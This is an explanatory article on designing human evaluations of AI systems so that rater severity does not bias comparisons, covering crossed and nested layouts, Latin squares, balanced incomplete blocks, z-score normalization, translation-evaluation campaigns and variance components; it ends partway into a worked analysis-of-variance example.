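# Crossed rater-system designs: separating rater effects from system effects in human evaluations of AI

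## Why a system's score depends on who rated it

In a crossed rater-system design, the same people score the outputs of every AI system being compared. Researchers use human evaluation for qualities that no automatic check can determine, such as whether a summary is coherent or a reply suits the person who asked. They usually average each system's scores and rank the systems by those averages. The averages reflect the raters as well as the systems, and a crossed design is meant to separate the two effects.

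A *system* is an AI model, or a configured version of one, that someone wants to compare with others. An *item* is one input that every system can respond to, such as a question or a document to summarize. An *output* is one system's response to one item. A *rater* is a person who scores outputs (many papers say annotator, judge or assessor), and a *rating* is the score one rater gives one output. If three systems each answer the same 100 questions, they produce 300 outputs, and two raters who each score all of them produce 600 ratings.

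Some raters give high marks to nearly everything and others hold back. This difference in *rater severity* can be large. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers scored eight language models on a narrow task, conveying a sentence's emotion in one to five emojis. Each rater scored all eight outputs for each of 290 sentences on a five-point scale, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. All three scored the same outputs, so the spread of about 1.5 points has to come from the raters. The best and worst models' averages were only 0.34 points apart. Differences between the raters' averages made up 22.1% of the total variation in the ratings (measured as squared distance from the overall average), while differences between the systems' averages made up 0.7%.

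Those percentages do not necessarily apply to other tasks, because emoji choice is a loosely defined criterion and there were only three raters. Systems can also differ by much more than they did there. In Steen and Markert's *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), people scored the coherence of summaries on a seven-point scale, and the four systems' averages ranged from 3.52 to 5.25.

Differences in severity can also make raters seem to disagree more than they do. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) calculated the reliability of crowdworkers' ratings of dialogues in two ways. The first calculation counted every difference between raters as noise, and the reliability of a single rating fell to zero on most of the qualities rated. The second allowed each rater a personal offset and showed agreement, because the raters largely put the dialogues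 in the same order but differed in how high they scored them. The two calculations gave the same result for transparency because raters hardly differed in severity on that quality.

### How an assignment can create a gap

An offset of this kind doesn't bias a comparison if it affects every system equally, but often it affects some systems more than others. Suppose every output of two systems, A and B, deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale. A lenient rater adds a point to every score, and a harsh rater subtracts one. Each system has 40 outputs, and each output goes to one rater. By chance, the lenient rater scores 30 of A's outputs and 10 of B's, and the harsh rater scores the rest.

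| System | Scored by the lenient rater (all 6s) | Scored by the harsh rater (all 4s) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | (30 × 6 + 10 × 4) / 40 = 5.5 |
| B | 10 | 30 | (10 × 6 + 30 × 4) / 40 = 4.5 |

A's one-point lead comes entirely from how the raters were assigned. Statisticians call this *confounding*. Two possible causes, here the system and the rater, vary together, so a difference in the averages may come from either. The same assignment can also hide a real difference. If B's outputs deserved a 6, B would average (10 × 7 + 30 × 5) / 40 = 5.5 and tie with A, even though B was the better system.

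Collecting more ratings does not remove the false gap. With 3,000 and 1,000 outputs in place of 30 and 10, the averages are still 5.5 and 4.5, and the larger sample makes the gap look more certain.

If each rater instead scores 20 outputs from each system, A averages (20 × 6 + 20 × 4) / 40 = 5, and so does B. The raters are as lenient and as harsh as before, and the scores are uncorrected, but the raters' offsets now affect both averages equally, so they cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Real differences between the systems remain. If B's outputs deserved a 6, B would average 6 and lead by one point.

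In the 30/10 version, both raters scored both systems, so an analyst can compare the systems within each rater. The lenient rater gave 6 to both systems and the harsh rater gave 4 to both, so this comparison shows no gap. If the lenient rater instead scores all of A and the harsh rater all of B, the comparison is no longer possible. A averages 6 and B averages 4. Two identical raters scoring systems that really were two points apart would produce the same data, so no calculation on the ratings can distinguish the two cases.

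### Two separate choices: systems and items

Experimental design has a name for what went wrong in that extreme case. A *factor* is anything that varies in a study and may change the result, and its *levels* are the particular values it takes. In a human evaluation, the systems, items and raters are all factors. The system factor in the emoji study had eight levels, one for each model. Camacho, Ezenarro and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data*, define two factors as *crossed* when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Raters are therefore crossed with systems if every rater scores every system. One factor is *nested* in another when each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other, as raters are nested in systems when each system has its own raters.

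Raters, items and systems form three pairs, and each pair can be crossed or nested. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) classifies psychological experiments by whether each pair is crossed or nested. Its participants correspond to raters, its targets (the faces or words that people respond to) to items, and its experimental conditions to systems. In AI evaluations, items are usually crossed with systems, since the same prompt can go to every model. Whoever plans the study must then decide whether to cross raters with systems and whether to cross raters with items.

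The tables below show how independent these decisions are. Each covers two raters, four items and two systems, and each cell lists the systems whose outputs the rater scores for that item. The first layout crosses raters with both systems and items, which takes 16 ratings.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Rater 2 | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B |

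In the next one raters are still crossed with systems, but each has a private set of items. It takes eight ratings.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A, B | A, B | – | – |
| Rater 2 | – | – | A, B | A, B |

Here, finally, raters share all the items but are nested in systems. This also takes eight ratings.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
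| Rater 1 | A | A | A | A |
| Rater 2 | B | B | B | B |

If the lenient rater is in the first row, the harsh rater is in the second, and every output deserves a 5, the layout with private items gives A and B an average of 5 each. The layout with shared items and separate raters gives A a 6 and B a 4, although both layouts use eight ratings. Sharing items doesn't remove the rater effect from the comparison, even though it looks fairer.

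When each rater has private items, the rater's leniency cannot be separated from the effect of the items. If Rater 1's scores run high, Rater 1 may be lenient, or items 1 and 2 may have drawn good outputs from both systems. Either cause raises the scores of A and B together, so the comparison between them stands. Judd and colleagues make the general point in terms of the standard error, which measures how much an estimated difference would vary from one study to the next. Differences between participants' averages contribute to the standard error of the difference between conditions when each participant sees only one condition, but not when each participant responds under both.

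Authors often conflate the two choices by writing "crossed" or "nested" without saying which pair of factors they mean. Steen and Markert call a design nested when every annotator has their own documents, and crossed when several annotators judge the same summaries. In both, each annotator judges all the systems. They recommend the nested design because they found that, for the same number of judgments, it reproduced the full study's system scores at least as well, and mostly better. This is not a recommendation to give every system its own raters, as in the third table above. Sadab and Sakhawat call their study completely crossed and mean that all three pairs of factors are crossed.

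Larger studies often mix the two. For each quality they studied, Steen and Markert split 100 documents into 20 blocks of five. Each block had its own three annotators, who judged five summaries of every document in it, four by systems and one a reference summary. This gave 60 annotators and 1,500 judgments per quality. Raters are crossed with systems throughout, but with items only within a block.

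Published papers seldom give enough detail to tell whether one system had more lenient raters than another. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems from 2017 to 2019 and found that only 26 fully described how annotators were matched to summaries. Of the 49 that used crowdworkers, only six did. Most evaluations gave the number of documents and the number of judgments per summary, but those figures don't show who rated which system. With three judgments each, 100 summaries could have been rated by three people or by 300.

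### From field plots to people and stimuli

The remedy comes from agricultural experiments in the 1920s. Ronald Fisher joined the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England in 1919, where differences in soil made crops hard to compare. A variety of wheat planted on better ground will outyield an equally good variety on poor ground, much as system A outscored system B. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) traces how quickly Fisher developed his solutions. In 1923 he published the first analysis of variance table, which divides the total variation in a set of results among its sources. By 1925 he had introduced randomization, the Latin square (a balanced layout in rows and columns) and blocking, which means grouping similar plots together and trying the treatments within each group. A rater who scores every system acts as a block, because that rater's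 peculiarities affect the scores of all the systems.

Fisher (1926) set out the principles in *The arrangement of field experiments*, an essay without any calculations. In a note on the essay, Fisher named two aims, to make experiments more precise and to obtain a valid estimate of their error, and remarked that experimenters had somewhat confused them. The distinction matters for ratings too, because balancing the raters makes a comparison fairer and more precise but does not by itself provide a valid estimate of its error. The principles were still proposals in 1926, and Speed points out that Fisher could not then have named a single experiment successfully designed and analyzed according to them.

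Frank Yates, who also worked at Rothamsted, addressed designs where the balance fails. *The principles of orthogonality and confounding in replicated experiments* (Yates, 1933) discussed orthogonality, the property of a layout that lets researchers estimate the effects of different factors separately, and warned of the dangers of layouts that lack it. The 30/10 assignment is a small example of those dangers. Two years later, in *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935), Yates told the Royal Statistical Society that randomized blocks and Latin squares, though they began in field trials, were useful in almost every branch of science and technology. Fields including psychology and education later adopted them.

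Psychology experiments often have people respond to words, pictures or faces. For a long time, the usual analysis treated the people as a sample from a wider population but treated the materials as if no others existed. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, credit a 1973 paper by Clark with changing this in the study of language. Clark argued that words and sentences differ from one another, as people do, and that a result that holds for one list of words may fail for another. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) made the same case for social psychology and showed that ignoring either the people or the stimuli in the analysis produces substantial bias.

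This rests on the distinction between fixed and random factors. A factor is *fixed* when the study is about its particular levels, and *random* when those levels stand for a larger population to which the conclusions should extend. In an evaluation of AI, the systems are normally fixed, because the reader wants to know about these models, not models in general. The items are usually random, as with those 290 Bangla sentences, which matter only as a sample. Raters can be either, depending on whether the claim is about this panel or about people like its members.

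Barr and colleagues give the example of a pet-food maker that tests two recipes for 28 days, serving one in the morning and the other in the evening and alternating the order. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams per meal of one recipe and 107.2 grams of the other. The test covers 56 meals but only seven cats. Some cats eat more at every meal, which raises the averages for both recipes without changing the difference between them. But a cat may also prefer one recipe, and seven cats' preferences are weak evidence of what other cats will eat.

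Raters can have preferences as well as offsets, which raises two questions about any crossed design. The first is whose opinion the estimated gap between two systems represents, and how much of the variation comes from systems, raters and items. The second is whether the design still works when raters disagree about which system is better (*rater-by-system interaction*) or change how they score as they work (*drift*). The 20/20 split worked because each rater's offset was the same for A and B and stayed constant from the first output to the last, but real raters may meet neither condition.

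## Allocating raters so that their severity cancels

In the 20/20 split, each rater scored as many of A's outputs as of B's, and the raters' offsets dropped out of the comparison. Many other allocations have the same effect, including some in which one rater does most of the work. A simple model of a rating shows which ones do:

rating = overall mean + system effect + rater effect + item effect + error

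Each effect is a number of points above or below the overall mean. A good system has a positive system effect, a lenient rater has a positive rater effect, and an item that every system handles well has a positive item effect. The error is whatever remains, for example because the rater's attention lapsed. The model is *additive*, meaning that a rater who is one point lenient is one point lenient to every system and on every item.

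An allocation of raters to systems is *orthogonal* if every rater scores the systems in the same proportions. This means the number of ratings a rater gives a system must equal the rater's total times the system's total, divided by the number of ratings in the whole study. The counts can be very unequal. Suppose the lenient rater scores 30 outputs from A and 15 from B, and the harsh rater scores 10 from A and 5 from B. Both score A twice as often as B. If every output deserves a 5, but the lenient rater gives each one a 6 and the harsh rater gives each one a 4, A averages (30 × 6 + 10 × 4) / 40 = 5.5 and B averages (15 × 6 + 5 × 4) / 20 = 5.5.

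The proof is short. Under the model, averaging all of A's ratings gives

A's average = overall mean + A's effect + weighted average of the rater effects + weighted average of the item effects + average error

where a rater's weight is the share of A's ratings that came from that rater. In an orthogonal allocation, this share equals the rater's share of all the ratings in the study. B's average therefore has the same weights and the same weighted average of rater effects, and subtracting one system's average from the other's removes it. Item effects cancel by the same argument if every item contributes the same share of each system's ratings.

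When the proportions differ, a false gap remains. It equals each rater's share of A's ratings minus their share of B's, multiplied by that rater's effect and summed over raters. For the 30/10 assignment, this gives (0.75 − 0.25) × 1 + (0.25 − 0.75) × (−1) = 1, which is A's false one-point lead.

Much smaller imbalances can reorder systems that are close together. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly competition in which people score most translations from 0 to 100. The four best systems for English to Italian averaged between 78.7 and 79.4. Suppose two raters differ in severity by 10 points, and the lenient one scores 55% of one system's outputs and 45% of another's. That split creates a false gap of one point between the two systems, which is more than the range among the top four.

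Random assignment makes the proportions equal only on average. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn in *Pearmut*, which describes their software for running translation evaluations, that a pessimistic annotator can still happen to see one model more often than others. If a coin flip sends each of 80 outputs to the lenient or the harsh rater, the false gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.22 points. With 8,000 outputs it falls to 0.02. But if the outputs are grouped into batches of ten from a single system, and a coin flip assigns each batch to a rater, then 80 outputs involve only eight flips and the standard deviation is 0.71. The noise that severity adds under random assignment therefore depends on the number of separate draws, while an orthogonal allocation removes it.

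### Complete blocks

In the simplest orthogonal design, each rater who scores an item scores every system's output for it. Each rater-item pair is then a *complete block*, a group of ratings that includes every system once. Within a block, the overall mean, the rater effect and the item effect are the same for systems A and B, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference between the systems and some error.

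Raters in this design need not share any items, and one can rate 40 documents while another rates five. If a rater quits, the design stays balanced as long as they finished their last document.

The drawback of a complete block is that each rater has to work through the same item once for every system. Kocmi and colleagues aimed to have people evaluate 18 systems per language pair, so each rater would have to read 18 translations of the same text. In some tasks this repetition also distorts the measurement, because people do an item differently the second time.

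### Latin squares and counterbalancing

A Latin square balances both raters and items without giving any rater the same item twice. In the square below, four raters score four systems on four items, and each cell names the system whose output the rater scores.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Rater 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Rater 3 | C | D | A | B |
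| Rater 4 | D | A | B | C |

In a Latin square with four raters as rows and four items as columns, each of the four systems appears once in every row and column. Each system's average therefore includes every rater's effect once and every item's effect once, so these effects cancel when the averages are compared. The square takes 16 ratings, against 64 if every rater scored every system on every item. A column can also stand for a set of items. With 100 prompts in four sets of 25, each rater gives 100 ratings and never reads a prompt twice.

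A single square provides little information for estimating error. Of its 16 independent pieces of information, one goes to the overall mean and three each to the systems, raters and items, leaving six for error. The square also depends heavily on the additive model, since a rater's liking for one system can be mistaken for an item effect. Researchers usually run several squares. They can also use the columns for positions in the viewing order, and a variant called the Williams square balances how often each system follows each of the others.

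Rijhwani, Rosenblum and colleagues (2023), in *User-Centric Evaluation of OCR Systems for Kwak'wala*, tested whether optical character recognition (OCR), which turns scanned pages into text, speeds up the transcription of old books in Kwak'wala, an endangered language of the Pacific coast of North America. Their three "systems" were typing a page from scratch, correcting the output of an OCR program, and correcting that output after a second model had repaired some of its errors. Someone who had transcribed a page once would be faster the next time, whatever the method, so they used Latin squares instead of having people repeat pages.

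The researchers divided nine transcribers into three groups of three and gave every group the same nine pages, arranged in three 3 by 3 squares. Each person transcribed each page once and used each method on three pages. This produced 81 timings, while a full crossing would have needed 243. Two of the nine already knew the language and its spelling, but each person used every method equally often, so a fast transcriber gave no method an advantage. The researchers discarded one timing because the transcription had too many errors, which slightly upset the balance. OCR cut transcription time by more than half.

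With two systems, the same idea gives the counterbalanced design that Westfall, Kenny and Judd analyzed for psychology experiments. The planner splits both the raters and the items into two groups.

| | Item set 1 | Item set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater group 1 | A | B |
| Rater group 2 | B | A |

Every rater scores both systems, every item receives ratings for both, and nobody sees an item twice. But balance across raters and balance across items can fail separately. Suppose group 1 has ten raters but group 2 ends up with five. Each rater still gives A and B the same number of ratings, so severity cancels. But two-thirds of A's ratings now come from set 1, compared with one-third of B's. If set 1 is a point easier than set 2, this adds a third of a point to A's average relative to B's. The analyst can correct this by computing the difference between A and B within each group and weighting the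 groups equally.

### When a rater can score only some systems

With many systems, even one output from each may be too much for one rater or one sitting. In a *balanced incomplete block design*, each block contains only some of the systems, but every pair of systems meets in the same number of blocks. Here are seven systems in blocks of three:

| Rater | Systems scored |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D |
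| 2 | A, C, G |
| 3 | A, E, F |
| 4 | B, C, E |
| 5 | B, F, G |
| 6 | C, D, F |
| 7 | D, E, G |

Each system appears three times, and each of the 21 possible pairs meets exactly once. Designers write *v* for the number of systems, *b* for the number of blocks, *k* for the number of systems per block, *r* for the number of blocks that contain a given system, and λ (lambda) for the number of blocks that contain a given pair. Counting A's partners in two ways gives the pair-count formula. A appears in r blocks and has k − 1 partners in each, which makes r(k − 1) meetings. A also meets each of the v − 1 other systems λ times. Therefore

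λ(v − 1) = r(k − 1)

In the example, 1 × 6 = 3 × 2. Counting all the ratings in two ways gives a second formula, bk = vr, which here is 7 × 3 = 7 × 3.

These equations restrict which designs are possible. With 18 systems in blocks of three, each system would have to appear 8.5 times for every pair to share exactly one block, which is impossible. Each pair must therefore share at least two blocks, which requires at least 102 blocks and 306 ratings. Fisher also proved that a balanced incomplete design never has fewer blocks than systems.

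The seven-system design is not orthogonal, because Rater 1 scores A but never C. If every output deserves a 5 and only Rater 1 is biased, adding a point to every score, then A, B and D average 5.33 while the other four systems average 5. The raw averages therefore need correcting, and the balanced pairs make a fair correction possible. The analyst subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, sums the results for each system, and multiplies each sum by k/(λv), which is 3/7 here. Rater 1's extra point raises that rater's average as much as the individual scores, so the subtraction removes it.

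The multiplier is needed because a system's own score pulls its block average toward it. Suppose A deserves a 6 and every other system a 5. The average in each of A's three blocks is 5.33, so A is 0.67 above it each time, for a sum of 2. B is 0.33 below the average in the block it shares with A and equal to the average in its other two, for a sum of −0.33. Multiplying these sums by 3/7 gives 0.857 for A and −0.143 for B, a difference of one point, which matches the difference between the scores they deserve.

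The correction costs some precision. The *efficiency factor* gives the precision of the corrected comparison as a fraction of what complete blocks would achieve with the same number of ratings and the same error per rating:

efficiency = v(k − 1) / (k(v − 1))

For seven systems in blocks of three, the efficiency factor is (7 × 2) / (3 × 6) = 0.78, so the study needs about 29% more ratings than one with complete blocks to measure a difference between systems with the same precision.

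A side-by-side comparison, where a rater sees two outputs together, is a block of size two. Its efficiency is (7 × 1) / (2 × 6) = 0.58 for seven systems and falls toward one-half as the number of systems grows. The table compares the arrangements, each with 42 ratings of seven systems. It gives the variance of the estimated difference (the standard error squared) as a multiple of the error variance of a single rating.

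| Systems per block | Blocks | Ratings per system | Meetings per pair | Variance of a difference | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The row for pairs assumes that the rater scores both outputs. If the rater only picks the better one, the vote does not record how much better it was, and the efficiency factor does not account for that loss. The factor can overstate how much information small blocks lose, because an analyst who treats rater severities as random can recover some of it from the differences between block averages. Block size may also affect how carefully people score.

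*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how block size affects annotation. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored them from 0 to 100, with one, two, three or four translations on the screen. The average time per segment (roughly a paragraph) fell from 77.8 seconds with one translation to 55.4 with two and 53.7 with three, then rose to 59.3 with four. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average with one per screen and by 17 with three, the lowest of the four settings. The researchers recommend three per screen. A stronger neighbor lowered a translation's score by about half a point, a small departure from the additive model.

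In that experiment, an annotator who worked on a document scored all 12 of its translations (ten different ones plus two repeats), whether on 12 screens or three. Each rater was therefore a complete block even when the screens were incomplete blocks, so a rater's general severity canceled at every screen size. The efficiency factor for blocks of three would apply only to offsets confined to one screen, such as a moment of strictness. Using the factor requires deciding which offset to remove and setting k to the number of ratings that share it. A study that shows outputs in pairs can still have raters as complete blocks if each rater scores every system equally often.

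Zouhar and colleagues describe a further danger when raters judge systems against one another but see only some of them together. A system compared mostly with the best competitors will look worse than one compared with weak competitors. Zouhar and colleagues see two remedies: comparing all systems with one another uniformly, or correcting the results afterward with a statistical model. A balanced incomplete design uses the first.

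### Connected designs

Analysts can still correct for rater severity in an unbalanced design if the design is *connected*. In a graph of the design, each system is a dot, and a line joins two systems if at least one rater scored both. The design is connected if there is a path along the lines between every pair of dots. Under a model with system and rater effects, analysts can then estimate the difference between every pair of systems.

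Suppose Raters 1 and 2 score only A and B, and Raters 3 and 4 score only C and D. A drawing that links each rater to the systems they score then has two separate pieces. If A and B were both a point better and Raters 1 and 2 were both a point harsher, every expected rating would stay the same, so we can't tell from the data whether A is better than C. One rater who scored both A and C would join the pieces and make that comparison possible.

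A connected design can still compare some systems imprecisely. If one rater scores systems A and B, another B and C, and a third C and D, then comparing A with D means adding up three differences. The variance of the result is 6 times the error variance of one rating, compared with 2 times if a single rater scores both A and D. Adding that rater to the chain reduces the variance to 1.5 times. These variances combine like electrical resistances, in series along the chain and in parallel when there are two routes. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (2011) develops this analogy by treating the graph of a design as an electrical network. A good design has many short routes between every pair of systems.

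### Testing allocations on translation ratings

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much the allocation of raters changes an evaluation's ranking of systems. They collected ratings of translations by systems from 2022, 15 for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. Seven professional translators rated the German translations and six rated the Chinese. They marked the errors in each translation, and a formula converted the errors into a score. For each of 181 documents, the same three raters scored every system's translation, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of segments (here usually single sentences).

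With three ratings of every translation, the researchers could simulate cheaper studies by selecting one rating per translation according to a given allocation rule. They ran 250 simulated studies for most settings and compared studies that followed the same rule, two at a time, to check how well they agreed. A comparison succeeds if every pair of systems that differs significantly in the first study is in the same order in the second, whether or not the difference is significant there. The *stable ranking probability* is the proportion of comparisons that succeed.

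Riley and colleagues chose a strict measure because milder ones, such as the average correlation between rankings, mostly reflected systems so far apart that almost any study would order them correctly. A study with no significant differences automatically passes the strict measure, so weak studies could look stable. In these data, though, many differences were large enough for nearly every simulated study to detect, and about a dozen other measures led to the same recommendations. They also acknowledge that a stable ranking may be biased.

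*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* compared three ways to group the work. With no grouping, a rater could receive more outputs from some systems than from others. In *system-balanced* grouping, each rater scored the systems equally often, but on different documents. In *pseudo-side-by-side* grouping, which forms complete blocks, a rater scored every system's translation of a document, one at a time. System-balanced grouping made rankings much more stable than no grouping, and complete blocks generally did better still. For German, complete blocks roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with no grouping.

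The additive model predicts the gain from system balance, because rater severity then cancels, but it does not predict the further gain from complete blocks. In the system-balanced studies, each system's scores covered the same documents and came from the raters in almost equal shares, so additive rater and document effects already canceled. The extra stability must come from canceling effects specific to one rater on one document, such as when a rater is strict about style in one subject area. Complete blocks cancel these effects because the same rater scores every system's translation of the document.

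Riley and colleagues compared studies that divided the documents equally among raters with studies that gave most of the documents to a few raters. Rankings were more stable with equal workloads for German, but with very unequal workloads for Chinese.

They trace the conflict to how the raters disagreed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. On single documents, pairs of German raters agreed more on the order of the systems (0.40) than pairs of Chinese raters did (0.29). Across all the documents a pair shared, the Chinese raters agreed more (0.85 against 0.69). Given enough documents, any one Chinese rater ranked the systems much as the others did. A study that gave one rater a large set of documents was therefore stable whichever rater it used, while dividing the set among three raters left each with a smaller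 and noisier portion.

Part of the Chinese result may come from the simulation. The Chinese documents formed only two sets, each with its own three raters. When a study used one rater per set, only nine combinations of raters were possible, so about one in nine pairs of studies on the same documents used practically identical ratings and agreed automatically. The German data had seven overlapping sets. Riley and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the languages, since the systems, raters, document lengths and sets also differed. They recommend equal workloads, as well as training and clear guidelines to reduce disagreement on individual documents.

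For the same budget, one rating per translation was consistently more stable than two ratings on half as many documents. New documents reduced the noise more than second ratings did. All of this evidence comes from expert raters on a single kind of task, and crowdworkers may behave differently.

### Whether normalization can replace balance

A common objection is that this planning is unnecessary because an analyst can put the raters on a common scale after the study, usually by converting their scores to *z-scores*. The analyst subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, then divides the results by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

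Riley and colleagues' evidence partly supports the objection. In studies without grouping, z-scores raised stability considerably, more than subtler or simpler adjustments did. For Chinese, normalized studies without grouping could be as stable as unnormalized ones with complete blocks. Z-scores also helped when workloads were very unequal, though for German those studies remained less stable than studies with equal workloads. When the design already had complete blocks and equal workloads, z-scores improved stability modestly. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores help most in studies that don't follow the paper's other recommendations.

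Those simulations assigned raters at random, so each rater usually scored a fair mixture of good and bad systems, and a rater's average score was a reasonable measure of severity. When the assignment is lopsided, the average is misleading, because a rater who scored mostly weak systems can have a low average without being severe.

In the 30/10 assignment, suppose A's outputs deserve a 5 and B's a 6. The lenient rater gives 30 sixes to A and 10 sevens to B, for an average of 6.25. The harsh rater gives 10 fours to A and 30 fives to B, for an average of 4.75. After the analyst subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, A averages −0.375 and B averages 0.375. B leads by 0.75, so the correction puts the systems in the right order but removes a quarter of the true one-point gap. If the lenient rater scores only A and the harsh rater only B, the correction removes the whole gap, however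 different the systems are.

Dividing by a rater's standard deviation has a similar weakness. A rater who happens to receive the best and the worst systems will have widely spread scores, and dividing shrinks that spread even if the rater uses the scale like everyone else. In a balanced design, subtracting each rater's average doesn't change any comparison between systems, so any benefit of z-scores comes from the division, which stops raters who use a wide range of scores from dominating the result.

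A better correction estimates system effects and rater effects together. In the 30/10 example, it compares the systems within each rater and gives the correct one-point difference. But the variance of this estimate is one-third larger than under a 20/20 split, so the 80 ratings give only as much precision as 60 balanced ones. If the design is disconnected, no correction can fully separate the two kinds of effect.

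### The 2025 and 2026 translation campaigns

Organizers of large evaluations must reconcile these principles with the time raters have. For most languages in the 2025 campaign, Kocmi and colleagues divided the work into tasks of about an hour, each done by one annotator. Each task covered a single domain, such as news, and contained translations from several systems. Mixing systems within a task limits the imbalance between raters but does not ensure equal proportions. Every segment received two annotations.

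All annotators working on the same language also completed an identical *control task*, which the organizers could use to model the annotators' biases and reliability. The task also links annotators whose other tasks do not overlap. The official scores were still plain averages, so their fairness depended on how evenly the tasks spread the systems across annotators. The number of annotators ranged from one (Czech to German and English to Czech) to 40 (English to Japanese). A language pair with one annotator has no differences in severity to cancel, but its ranking reflects only that person's judgment.

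For that campaign, Kocmi and colleagues report agreement as the correlation between annotators' scores on the control task. This correlation would stay the same if one annotator scored everything 20 points lower, so it cannot be used to detect differences in severity.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, 2026) planned to use Zouhar and Kocmi's software for a contrastive evaluation in 2026, in which annotators see several translations together. It also planned to have people evaluate almost every submitted system. To make this feasible, it proposed *dynamic sampling*, which gradually gives weaker systems fewer ratings. Zouhar and Kocmi's software has an option of this kind that usually picks the models with the best scores so far and sometimes picks at random.

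Dynamic sampling saves effort on systems that have no chance of winning, but it makes the design less orthogonal, because annotators who work mostly late in the campaign see a larger share of strong systems than those who work early. Suppose system A deserves a 6 and system B a 5, and that a harsh rater scores one point too low and a lenient rater one point too high. The harsh rater first scores 20 outputs from each system, and the lenient rater then scores 30 from A and 10 from B. A averages (20 × 5 + 30 × 7) / 50 = 6.2 and B averages (20 × 4 + 10 × 6) / 30 = 4.67, so the measured difference is 1.53 points instead of 1. If the lenient rater goes first, the difference is 0.47.

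Zouhar and colleagues present simple averages as an advantage of contrastive scoring, and those averages were fair in their experiment, where annotators scored every translation of a document. With dynamic sampling, the averages would partly reflect differences in annotators' severity. But each contrastive screen is an incomplete block that a single annotator scored, so comparisons within a screen remain free of that annotator's severity however often each system appears.

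## Estimating system differences and rater variance

The additive model covers only a rater's general severity, but raters also have preferences. One may enjoy long answers and favor the system that writes them, while another is strict only about legal questions. Analysts represent such tendencies with *interaction* terms, which let the effect of one factor depend on the level of another. With raters, items and systems, the full model is

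rating = overall mean + system + rater + item + rater-by-system + item-by-system + rater-by-item + rater-by-item-by-system + error

The systems are fixed, so the analyst estimates the differences between them. The rater, item, interaction and error terms are random, so the analyst estimates the variance of each, which measures how widely its values spread. The table adapts the definitions that Judd and colleagues give for psychology experiments.

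| Variance component | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| Rater | Some raters give higher scores than others overall |
| Item | Some items receive higher scores than others overall |
| Rater-by-system | The gap between two systems differs from rater to rater |
| Item-by-system | The gap between two systems differs from item to item |
| Rater-by-item | Particular raters score particular items high or low, whichever system responded |
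| Rater-by-item-by-system | The gap differs between rater-item pairs in ways that neither the rater nor the item explains alone |
| Error | A rater would score the same output differently on another occasion |

When every rater scores every system on every item, the rater, item and rater-by-item effects cancel from a comparison between systems. The other four components contribute to the standard error of that comparison. Rater-by-system variance therefore makes the comparison less precise even when it is much smaller than the rater variance, which has no effect.

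The item-by-system component also includes random variation in each system's outputs. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so if each system produces only one output per item, the analysis cannot separate a lucky answer from a consistent strength on that item.

### Components that a design cannot separate

If each rater scores each output only once, the three-way interaction can't be separated from the error. Suppose a rater gives one output two points more than the other terms predict. The rater may consistently like how that system handles that item, or may have been in a good mood. A second rating of the same output by the same rater would help to distinguish these explanations, but a rating by someone else would not.

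*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had the same limit with four crossed factors. It analyzed 432,000 automated scores, one for each combination of 1,000 complaints, 36 personas, two sets of rewrites and six orders of the answer options. The four-way interaction therefore could not be separated from the residual (the variation the other terms leave unexplained).

Designs that save ratings merge more of the components. The following combinations come from the formulas of Judd and colleagues.

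| Design, with one rating per rater and output | Components that merge |
|---|---|
| Every rater scores every system on every item | Three-way interaction with error |
| Raters score every system, but on private items | Item with rater-by-item; item-by-system with three-way interaction and error |
| Counterbalanced, with one system per rater and item | Rater-by-item with three-way interaction and error |
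| Each system has its own raters, who share the items | Rater with rater-by-system; rater-by-item with three-way interaction and error |

An analyst can also merge components by leaving terms out of the model. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fitted a crossed model with effects for brand, language, provider and prompt but no interactions. Its residual therefore contains interactions as well as variation between repeats, and the paper warns against calling it pure repeat noise.

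### A three-rater example by hand

Suppose three raters each score two outputs from system A and two from system B. Each of the 12 outputs answers a different prompt, so every effect that involves items becomes part of the residual.

| | A | B | Rater's average | A's average minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 7 | 3 |
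| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

Analysis of variance divides the variation among these 12 ratings into four sums of squares:

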